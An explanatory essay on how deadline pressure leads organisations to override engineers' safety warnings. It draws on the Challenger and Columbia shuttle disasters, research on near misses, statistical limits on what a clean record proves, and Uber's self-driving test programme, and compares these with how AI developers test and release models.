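# How schedule pressure overrides engineering warnings at AI and self-driving car developers

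## What safety culture, a warning and schedule pressure are

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats hazards when safety competes with other goals. It matters most when someone inside the organisation reports a problem close to a deadline. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger. Before its launch in January 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that flying at temperatures below the range the booster rockets were designed for raised the risk of failure. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a comparison of past disasters with AI development, write that pressures at both NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from controlling the decision. The launch, already delayed several times, went ahead, and all seven crew members died.

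Companies that build self-driving cars and large AI models also work to deadlines, such as a demonstration for investors, a permit to run cars without a driver, or a launch ahead of a rival's. Their engineers, testers and managers have sometimes warned of unfinished tests, weak safeguards or known faults shortly before a deadline. An Uber manager sent such a warning by email days before one of the company's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

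A warning here is a report from inside the developer that a hazard, fault, shortcut or gap in testing needs attention. It can be a bug ticket, a chat message or a remark in a meeting. Schedule pressure is pressure to meet a date or milestone. It can come from managers, investors, pay or a rival's launch. An override occurs when someone who knows of a warning decides to proceed without resolving it.

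Nobody has to give an order for schedule pressure to work. In December 1999 a signal failed near Glenbrook, west of Sydney. A commuter train driver asked if he could pass it, and the controller told him "Yeah, mate, you certainly are." The train ran into the back of a tourist train and seven people died. As Australia's aviation regulator recounts in CASA's *Safety behaviours* (2019), the inquiry found that staff had neither effective training nor regular reminders that safety came first. It was only to be expected that they would pursue their normal goal, which was running on time. The pressure can also act through what gets left undone. When investigators examined the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, they found that the plant had deferred maintenance because its schedule left little time for it, according to Strauch (2015), in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations,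 or should we?*

### From Chernobyl to James Reason

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and expanded on it in 1988. Both reports left its meaning open. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure safety issues at nuclear plants take overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

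The group wrote that an operator's safety policy should make plain that safety comes first, "overriding if necessary the demands of production or project schedules". It also said that staff should be able to do safety work without undue haste, and that managers should not base rewards on output alone. The group expected everybody in the industry to answer "But this is what we do already", so it added signs that an outsider could check, such as the number of pending work orders and how long safety systems are out of service.

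The idea has since spread well beyond reactors. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces a version of the IAEA's definition, in use by 2016, that no longer mentions nuclear plants. RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, says in *What is safety culture?* that there is no universal definition and lists four competing ones, including "the way we do things around here".

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, argued in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) that a safe culture is for practical purposes an informed one, in which the people who run a system know the current state of its hazards. Where accidents are rare, they have to learn this from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Much of the data on near misses exists only if people admit their mistakes, so an informed culture needs a reporting culture. People will report only if they trust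 the organisation to treat them fairly. This requires a just culture, in which everyone understands which conduct deserves punishment and which does not. CASA describes two further elements of the model. In a flexible culture, the usual hierarchy can give way to a flatter, professional structure. In a learning culture, people have the will and the competence to draw the right conclusions from safety information and to carry out major reforms.

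Reason uses three aircraft technicians, who each miss the same kind of crack, to show how hard it is in a just culture to separate errors that deserve blame from those that don't. The first uses the work stand and bright lights that the airline requires but still misses the crack. The second walks under the aircraft with a flashlight to save himself effort. The third also uses a flashlight, but he is on a short-handed shift with a broken stand and no strong lights, and the aircraft is due to leave very soon. He has broken the same rule as the second, but Reason regards him as a victim of circumstances for which the company is responsible. Schedule pressure at a technology company often creates a similar situation, in which the tester who skips a test is easy to identify but the person who set the deadline is several levels away.

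Reason believes that even an excellent safety culture will leave some gaps in a complicated system's defences, and that a good culture differs from a bad one in what the organisation does about the weaknesses "it actually knows about". Warnings are therefore a good place to look when judging a safety culture.

### Culture, climate and written policy

Most attempts to measure safety culture use questionnaires, which capture safety climate, or how employees see safety at one moment. Culture changes more slowly and is harder to see. Strauch describes a researcher named Walker who worked part-time at a grain company for two years. At the safety specialist's monthly meetings, the men either ignored the specialist or openly challenged the company's ideas about safety. They had built their own counterculture, which Walker could observe because they had come to trust him.

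Safety culture also differs from written policy. Reason distinguishes what an organisation is (its members' beliefs and values) from what it has (structures, controls, policies), and he thinks it needs both. Structures and policies are easier to change than beliefs, and new routines can in time alter beliefs. Policies are also easier to inspect, so some measurements of culture assess policies instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scoring of the safety documents that AI companies publish, gives OpenAI 25% for having "a strong speak-up culture" because its framework lets any employee raise concerns under a dedicated policy but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. That is a fair criticism of the document, but it reveals little about what happens when an engineer at the company objects to a launch. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey,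 Kroll and colleagues argue more generally that engineers tend to treat culture as something one can install, like an operating system.

### How the two kinds of developer work

A self-driving car developer tests on public roads, so its mistakes can injure strangers before it has a product to sell. A test operator sits in the car and must take over when the system fails. A disengagement occurs whenever the operator takes control or the software hands it back, and engineers study the recordings to find the cause. Managers set milestones such as driving a certain distance without a disengagement, completing a route in front of visitors, or removing the operator. Disengagement counts are easy to misread because they fall when the software improves and also when operators learn to wait longer before intervening. Operators are not a dependable safeguard either, because people who only monitor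 automation grow complacent and lose track of the situation, as Kroll and colleagues note. Warnings at these companies tend to come from operators, staff who review recordings, and managers who run the fleet.

AI models move through longer stages. A training run, which can last for months, produces the model. Developers run evaluations, structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves, during and after training, then weigh the results in a launch review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to testing for dangerous capabilities both during development and before deployment. According to its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's risk assessments also draw on outside research, experts, experience with models already in use and investigations of serious incidents. Some reviews are release gates, which a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions.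 OpenAI added one for its Astra model, requiring an evaluation of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) before wider use inside the company.

Evaluations come under more schedule pressure when more work is left until after training, because that work has to fit between the finished model and the launch date. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that developers settle most questions before the final training run: how much risk they will tolerate, which test results should trigger extra safeguards, and which safeguards they will probably need. Only measuring the model itself and an open-ended search for unexpected risks would remain for the end. This leaves less to do before launch, but the remaining work is the most likely to reveal problems, and it comes when a delay is most disruptive.

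### The path of a warning

A warning can fail at any of five steps. First, somebody must notice the hazard. CASA recounts that at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, meeting production targets meant running the plant in what staff called alarm mode. Operators dealt with 300 to 400 alarms a day and became desensitised to them, and an explosion in 1998 killed two people. At an AI developer, people may instead have no time to run an evaluation, so there is no alarming result for anyone to notice.

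The person who notices a problem must then raise it. They may stay silent if the team lacks psychological safety, the shared belief that nobody will punish a colleague for speaking up. CASA lists fewer hazard reports than expected as a symptom of a poor safety culture, though it is easy to mistake that silence for a lack of problems.

Next, whoever hears the warning must pass it on to someone who can act. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, workers had left a piece of pipework with a temporary cover and no safety valve. The next crew was not told at the shift change and used the pipework, and 167 people died. In offices, people more often soften a warning as they pass it up to their managers. Kroll and colleagues mention a Meta executive who named her conference room "Only Good News".

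Someone with authority must then decide whether to act on the warning. Reason writes that the Soviet nuclear safety committee in Moscow received notice of Chernobyl's planned experiment in January 1986 and did nothing to stop it before April. He also cites Barings, the London bank that collapsed in 1995. Its managers had noticed that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the accounts of their Singapore office, and the treasurer later explained that "there was always something else more pressing". A right to raise concerns does not determine how managers respond to them. For Kroll and colleagues, that depends on whether the organisation has agreed in advance to treat a certain kind of concern as decisive, so that nobody has to argue the point each time.

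Last, somebody must answer the person who gave the warning. Otherwise that person has reason to think reporting is pointless and may not mention the next hazard. Some evidence suggests that this step is weaker than the permission to speak. In 2023, Siegl, Clarke and colleagues surveyed 3,480 workers in Britain's nuclear industry for *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*. On a five-point scale, the workers averaged 3.81 for feeling safe to raise a concern and 3.44 for confidence that anyone would act on it.

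An override happens only at the point of decision, but other failures can look the same from outside. Suppose a tester reports, two days before a launch, that an AI model gives dangerous instructions in 2% of attempts. If the director reads the report and launches anyway, the director has overridden the warning. If the report sits in a channel the director never opens, the warning was lost. Or the director might have a second team repeat the test, learn that the tester had used a version without its output filter, and record that the finished product blocks the instructions. Rejecting the warning is then reasonable, even if an unrelated fault later causes harm. If the tester ran out of time and never ran the test, nobody made a warning, although schedule pressure may be just as much to blame. Overrides that do no visible harm also risk normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually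 come to accept departures from safe practice as standard.

Real cases are harder to classify. In June 2009 a Washington subway train under automatic control hit a stationary train, and nine people died. Staff had tested the track circuit there six months earlier and found it failing. They replaced components two months before the crash, did more maintenance in the final week, and still got unreliable signals. According to Strauch, the transit authority did not slow the trains. The organisation had the information, but whether anyone overrode a warning depends on whether a person with the power to slow the trains knew the last test results.

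### What counts as evidence

Answering that kind of question requires evidence of who knew what, and when. The best evidence comes from investigations with legal powers, whose staff can demand records, question witnesses and check accounts against data. Strauch, who worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an airliner inquiry as drawing on hundreds of flight-recorder measurements as well as cockpit recordings, radar, interviews and company files. Company post-mortems are the next best source. Their writers have access that no outsider has, and an admission that hurts the company deserves weight, but the company chooses the scope and decides what to publish.

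Leaked messages rank third. Their writers usually did not yet know the outcome, but the leaker picks the extract, and a reply that changes its meaning may be missing. A lawsuit starts as one side's untested allegation, so it ranks below leaked messages until a court examines it. Internal documents and sworn testimony that emerge during the case can rank much higher. Surveys cannot show what happened to a particular warning. Resignation statements rank last. The people who write them were there, but they tend to judge the company instead of describing a decision, and confidentiality terms or a grievance may shape what they write. This order suits the question of whether someone overrode a given warning. An anonymous survey is better than any accident report for learning how common silence is.

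Hindsight bias affects even the best sources. It is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical episodes, and those who were told how an episode ended rated that ending as more likely than people who weren't told did. A large engineering project may have hundreds of open faults on the day of a launch, and after an accident one of them looks like a clear warning. *Safety Reporting and Honest Disclosure*, a chapter of Sidney Dekker's book *Just Culture*, allows for this bias when it says that many accidents seem, "certainly in hindsight", to have followed earlier warning events. A fair reader compares a warning with the others that the same manager received that week and asks whether it stood out at the time.

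The other distortion is selection. Warnings become public mostly after harm, and a warning that was handled well leaves little trace beyond a closed ticket. Suppose a developer's staff give 200 warnings in a year. Managers resolve 180 and override 20, and one of the 20 ends in an injury. The public learns only of that one. Such cases are good evidence of how overrides happen, but nobody could work out from them how often the company overrides warnings or how often an override leads to harm. Safety researchers meet the same difficulty when they try to prove that reporting works. Dekker and Laursen point out that serious incidents in very safe systems are already so rare that counting fewer of them cannot demonstrate learning.

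### Whether safety culture explains anything

Critics object that the concept of safety culture is circular, because investigators infer a bad culture from an accident and then use it to explain that accident. The explanation is empty if the accident is the only evidence of the bad culture. Strauch quotes a complaint in a 2007 journal editorial that it had become "convenient" for investigators to gather up their findings and blame an inadequate safety culture.

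Measuring culture before an accident avoids this circularity, and Siegl and colleagues did something close to that. They had 67 government inspectors rate the safety performance of the 15 nuclear organisations whose workers took the survey. Organisations that the inspectors rated highly scored better on the overall measure and on all six of its dimensions. Nobody inferred these scores from an accident, but the study doesn't show that they predict accidents, because the researchers found no accident or incident data reliable enough to compare sites. Inspectors may also know a site's reputation as well as its workers do, so reputation may have influenced both sets of scores. Strauch reviews an earlier study of American nuclear plants that did use operating records. Plants with better survey results had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns and similar problems, though the relationship was moderate.

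Other results cast doubt on safety culture surveys. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in 2013, weeks before one of its helicopters struck a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. Their paper, *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (2022), reports that the survey rated the squadron very mature in balancing safety against the mission and in handling rule-breaking, the same matters that the accident investigation named as causes. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares a 2003 survey of Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with what came to light after a very serious incident there in 2004. The survey had missed that workers followed procedures and reported incidents far less than they believed.

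These comparisons also have a selection problem. The Dutch researchers chose the squadron's accident because it followed their survey. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members had replied, and the paper leaves out squadrons with equally good scores and no accident. This one case shows that a good score doesn't prove an organisation is safe, but it cannot show that good scores predict accidents, although the paper's title suggests they do. Together with the nuclear results, it suggests that surveys pick up real differences between organisations on average but are a weak guide to whether one organisation will heed its next warning.

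Strauch proposes that accident investigators examine a company's decisions before inferring anything about its safety culture. They first identify the company's actions that contributed to the accident and ask whether it would have happened without them. They then ask whether managers acted contrary to information they had or despite a self-evident danger. This procedure suits overridden warnings well because investigators can check a message with a date and a named recipient.

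## How repeated success makes a known fault look acceptable

The fault that destroyed Challenger was years old, and many people at NASA and its contractor knew about it. The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints to keep burning gas from escaping. After some flights, inspectors found soot behind a ring or found that hot gas had eroded it. But the shuttle had returned safely 24 times in a row, so the damage came to seem normal.

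In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for this gradual acceptance of departures from a standard. At NASA it followed a repeating cycle. Inspectors found a sign of danger, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the next shuttle flew. The risk accepted after one review became the standard for the next. The standard therefore went from conservative in 1977 to very risky by 1986, although nobody had decided to change it.

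The Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* documents this drift in NASA's paperwork. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, went back through the reviews that NASA held before each flight. One gave figures for the erosion and recorded limited concern. A later one referred back to those figures. After that, the reviews mentioned erosion only as another instance of no concern. The booster project also did not classify it as an anomaly, so no anomaly report tracked the problem from one flight to the next.

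Normalising a danger differs from recklessness because a reckless manager recognises that the danger is unacceptable and goes ahead anyway, while someone who has normalised it sincerely thinks it is ordinary. It also differs from risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by a named person to operate with a known hazard. Under risk acceptance, the original standard stays in force and the record shows that the organisation is working outside it.

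In July 1985, after gas had damaged the backup ring in one joint, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, both imposed the constraint and waived it for six flights in a row, so that waiving it became routine. The waivers looked like risk acceptance, and each had a name on it, but neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the official above him who approved launches, knew that the constraint existed.

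### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On 27 January NASA called off a launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F. The forecast alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site in Florida, asked them to recommend a launch temperature and said this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

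They first raised the problem with Marshall's managers by phone at 5:45 p.m. One of them, Judson Lovingood, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz told the commission that it was his decision not to take the matter higher.

A longer teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that a ring has to move into place within a fraction of a second of ignition. Tests suggested that for the first 170 milliseconds, the backup ring would still stop gas that got past the first one. After that, nobody could rely on it. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly, and Boisjoly compared sealing a gap with it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

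Boisjoly's flight evidence came mainly from two launches. In January 1985 a shuttle had flown with its rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, and gas had passed the first ring in both boosters. It left "jet black" grease along 80 degrees of arc in one joint and 110 degrees in the other. Someone on the line objected that a shuttle launched at 75°F that October also had soot behind a ring. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had been much worse. Asked to quantify the risk, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get data on the resilience of cold rubber since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

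The flight records contained better evidence than the discussion of temperature had used, because it had compared only flights with damaged seals and left out the undamaged ones. The Rogers Commission later counted both. Hot gas had damaged seals on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer and on all three colder launches. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the three coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be under 2%. That figure overstates how obvious the pattern was, because the 61°F dividing line was drawn after the accident and three flights are a small group. Still, the engineers could have made the comparison that evening.

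Marshall's managers rejected the recommendation. George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. A harsher version of his remark circulated afterwards: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the commission that this version took him out of context, but accepted that he might have used some of those words.

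Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers, including Lund, made the decision. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst flight so far and still seal, and that the backup ring would hold if the first did not. At about 11 p.m. they told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

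Lund had changed his mind without learning anything new about how cold affects rubber. He later told the commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly. Of that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and it took him several days to notice that the roles had switched. Boisjoly described the same reversal. It mattered because the evidence was inconclusive, and uncertainty delays a launch when managers must prove that it is safe but not when engineers must prove that it is dangerous.

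It was also almost impossible for the engineers to prove that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, told Boisjoly that five of the seals did not fail even on the day of the accident. A "proof" the night before that all of them would fail would have been wrong. A seal with a one-in-six chance of failing is far too dangerous to fly, but no engineer can prove in advance that it will fail.

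About fifteen minutes after the teleconference ended, Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by phone about rough seas in the booster recovery area. He did not mention the argument about the seals. He considered it a matter for his own level of management and believed Thiokol had resolved it. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director all told the commission they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Challenger lifted off at 36°F. A seal in the right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds.

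### Misconduct or mistake

The commission found that Thiokol's management reversed itself "at the urging of Marshall" and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. But Vaughan found in the National Archives that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and had followed it consistently. She told Times Higher Education that what she had taken for violations were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules", and she concluded that the commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used. Like many people who drew on the commission's report, she had expected to write that managers knowingly traded safety for schedule. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that at first the decision looked like the work of "amoral, calculating managers".

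Her reading explains some things that the other does not. The waivers began half a year before the launch, so the pressure of that evening cannot explain them. Hardy refused to overrule the contractor. Even Boisjoly, the strongest opponent of the launch, told the commission that he had a "comfort basis" for flying with eroded rings at temperatures within past experience. Engineers and managers had both accepted the erosion, and they disagreed that evening only about the conditions under which it was acceptable.

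But people can follow the rules and still be under schedule pressure. Boisjoly felt that management was under a lot of pressure to launch, and Mulloy's remark about April was about the schedule. The witnesses disagree on how much this pressure mattered. McDonald testified that NASA found the 53°F limit unacceptable and therefore directed Thiokol to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol itself had asked for the break. Mason said the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him, and that engineers probably reacted to them more than managers did, since managers deal with people all the time.

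Vaughan is more convincing about the years before the launch than about the night before it. By January 1986 almost everyone regarded damaged rings as an acceptable risk, and they could think so without bad motives. But on the night before the launch, the engineers said plainly that this flight was outside the accepted risk. The four Thiokol managers overrode their warning, and so did the Marshall managers who had heard the first recommendation and accepted its reversal. They may all have done so in good faith, believing the shuttle was safe. Moore and Aldrich did not override the warning, because it never reached them.

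### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which it had pictures. Managers had become convinced "with little corroboration" that a foam strike could not be a concern, according to *Mission out of Control* (2024), a presentation hosted by a NASA alumni group.

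The board also found schedule pressure. NASA headquarters had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board thought this deadline might have influenced how managers handled a foam strike in October 2002 as well as the one on Columbia. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried through three routes to get images of the damaged wing, but mission managers did not pursue any of the requests. The board noted that the engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, this time without the images they would have needed as evidence.

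NASA had known the history of Challenger for 17 years, so knowing about normalisation of deviance was evidently not enough to stop it. Partly for this reason, the board recommended an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme's budget and schedule. Later research by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, who studied two decades of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed flights, suggests that the problem also affects what people report. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), staff were less likely to report near misses when the safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when the agency put safety ahead of other goals.

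### What people learn from a lucky escape

A scorched O-ring on a shuttle that landed safely is a near miss. People could see it as a success, because the crew came home, or as a failure that luck prevented. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested which interpretation people choose. Participants, who included students, NASA employees and NASA contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission in one version, a near miss in another, and a failure in a third.

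Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. Chance decided whether the mission failed, so participants judging only the quality of the decisions should have rated the near miss and the failure about the same.

In a second set of experiments, participants who had information about a near miss chose a riskier option more often than those who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that these participants did not necessarily think failure was less probable, but the same probability felt less dangerous to them. It would have been sensible to lower the estimated chance of failure a little, since a system's survival is some evidence that it is safe, but that explanation did not fit the results well.

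After studying spacecraft, the researchers turned to hurricanes. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue that a storm that does no harm by luck can wrongly lower people's sense of the danger. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

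Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but that seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, reads this line of research more pessimistically. He says people told that only luck saved them are about as likely to take precautions as people who have heard of no near miss. A frightening account may therefore cancel the false reassurance without making people more careful than they were before.

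The first finding, about how people rate decisions, is an example of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a 2023 study replicated a 1988 experiment on medical decisions. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count were swayed by them, by 0.64 standard deviations. The bias can also hurt people who give warnings. Accounting researchers asked 89 experienced auditors to evaluate a junior colleague who had spent extra time checking something suspicious, and the auditors gave lower ratings when the checking found no error. An engineer who delays a launch over a fault that turns out to be harmless can expect to be judged in much the same way.

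Evidence on the second finding, that near misses lead to more risk-taking, is less consistent outside the laboratory. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and the study found no sign that this made South Carolinians less willing to evacuate when Fran approached. Research reviewed in *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* found that some farmers become more careful after a close call, while others conclude that they have things under control.

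One possible reason is that a near miss frightens a farmer who almost loses a hand, but not an engineer who reads about soot on a recovered booster. If so, developers of AI and self-driving cars are more like the engineer. Their managers usually learn of near misses from log entries, and the damage is often small, as in the frequent minor collisions that the Uber manager complained about in 2018.

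### What a clean record can prove

The reassurance that a run of successes ought to give can be calculated. Suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, independent of the others. The chance of getting through *n* flights without one is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

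(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Dividing three by the number of consecutive successes gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger was lost, it gives 12.5%, and the exact equation gives 11.7%. The record was compatible with losing about one shuttle in every nine flights. It was also compatible with a far lower rate, because the bound is only the highest rate the record doesn't rule out. In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000. They would have needed some 300,000 flights without a loss to show that from experience alone. By its retirement in 2011, the shuttle had flown 135 times and suffered two losses, a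 rate of 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 70%.

Developers can test software on larger samples, but software also reaches more people. If a developer runs an AI model 1,000 times and it never gives dangerous instructions, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3% per run. If people then use the model a million times a day, that bound allows up to 3,000 dangerous answers daily. Lowering the bound to one a day would take three million clean runs. If the model actually fails once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 runs will miss the fault about nine times in ten, and users will encounter it about 100 times a day.

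Deaths are so rare that a self-driving car developer needs years of driving to show that its system is as safe as a human driver. Human driving in the United States results in a little over one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its system does no worse than one per 100 million, a developer needs about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 500 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would take 12 years. A single death raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and the developer will have changed the software many times before it gets there. Minor crashes and other near misses happen much more often, so they can reveal a problem years earlier if the developer does not treat them as successes.

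### "It has worked so far"

Managers who rely on past success are usually making an argument with three premises:

1. The system has run many times with this fault, and no disaster followed.
2. If the fault were dangerous enough to matter, that many runs would probably have revealed it.
3. The next run will take place under conditions like those of the earlier ones.

If all three premises are true, it is reasonable to conclude that the next run is safe enough. Engineers reason this way every day, often rightly. But the argument is also persuasive when a premise is false, because the first is easy to check and usually true, and people may not notice that they have assumed the other two.

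The assumption of similar conditions was false for Challenger, because no shuttle had launched with its rings below 53°F. With no earlier trials in the 20s or 30s, the rule of three sets no limit on the risk of a launch at those temperatures. Mulloy was right that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing criteria, but those flights did not show whether the rings would work in freezing weather. Boeing relied on a similar assumption with the 737 MAX. Kroll and colleagues recount that the company argued to regulators that a new subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence, although the airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. AI developers face this problem whenever they retrain a model or give it new tools, because the earlier tests were run on a different system. They also face it at release, because some people will deliberately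 look for inputs that the testers never tried.

The assumption that a dangerous fault would already have caused an accident was also false for Challenger. Even if every launch had been warm, 24 successful flights could not have ruled out a loss rate of one in nine. For the same reason, 1,000 clean runs are too few to show that an AI model used a million times a day is safe.

Counting only whether a disaster followed treats a flight with a scorched O-ring the same as a flight with a clean one. Feynman objected to this in his appendix. Thiokol's managers had treated the partial erosion of a ring as evidence of a threefold safety margin, but the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a clue that something was wrong. All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster returned safely, but the seals escaped damage from hot gas on only 17 of them.

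## How milestones shape testing: Uber's self-driving programme

Unlike NASA's managers, who accepted damaged O-rings because the shuttle kept landing safely, Uber's managers had no such record to reassure them. In early 2018 the company's self-driving cars were struggling to meet an internal target, and the team that built them was preparing to show its progress to a new chief executive. On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

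Every self-driving car sometimes mistakes something harmless, such as a reflection or a cloud of exhaust, for an obstacle and brakes. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by making the software wait for stronger evidence, but the car then also responds later to real hazards. Suppose a car brakes for nothing once every 10 miles on average and meets a real emergency once every 10,000 miles. On a 10-mile demonstration ride, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%, and the chance of an emergency is 0.1%. A team judged on that ride has a lot to gain from making the car slower to brake, and the ride will almost certainly not include an emergency in which the delay could be dangerous.

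Ordinary deadline stress makes people hurry through the planned tests or skip some, and another month would usually help. When managers reward a milestone, such as a smooth ride or a number of miles, they also change which tests people choose to run and which results count as failures. The team rushes to fix faults that would spoil the milestone and puts off those that would not show up, so another month might only give it longer to polish the ride.

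Milestones can also distort reporting. A developer can lower its disengagement count by letting the software keep control for longer in doubtful situations. This criticism of California's annual reporting rule appears in the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on Herzberg's death, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report is the best source on the car, its operator and the company's safety arrangements, but most of what the public knows about Uber's targets comes from press reports based on leaked documents and unnamed employees.

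### The targets and the chief executive's ride

Uber founded its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015. By the time of the crash the unit had over 1,000 staff, and its centre in Tempe had 40 Volvo SUVs and 254 test operators, according to the NTSB.

Documents described in IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* show what the unit measured at an earlier stage, when its cars drove a little over 20,000 miles a week and operators had to intervene about once a mile. It counted the miles between interventions of any kind, between interventions that prevented possible harm, and between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking. A car can score better on the last measure by judging better when to brake hard, or simply by braking hard less often.

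By March 2018, Uber's target in Arizona was 13 miles per intervention, and its cars were struggling to reach it. The New York Times reported this from company documents and two people familiar with the operation (Autofile, 2018). *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* (Matousek) cites figures of more than 5,500 miles for Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, and 1,200 for General Motors. The comparison is rough because Waymo and General Motors reported their own results, from California, but differences in roads and counting alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

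Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in August 2017, had considered closing the self-driving unit. He changed his mind and planned to ride in one of its cars in April 2018. The Arizona team saw his visit as a critical chance to show progress, according to the New York Times account quoted by Boing Boing (2018). Autofile adds that the unit was under growing pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. Meanwhile, its cars were driving much more. Matousek reports that their total test mileage rose from one million in September 2017 to over three million by the crash, an average of more than 70,000 miles a week.

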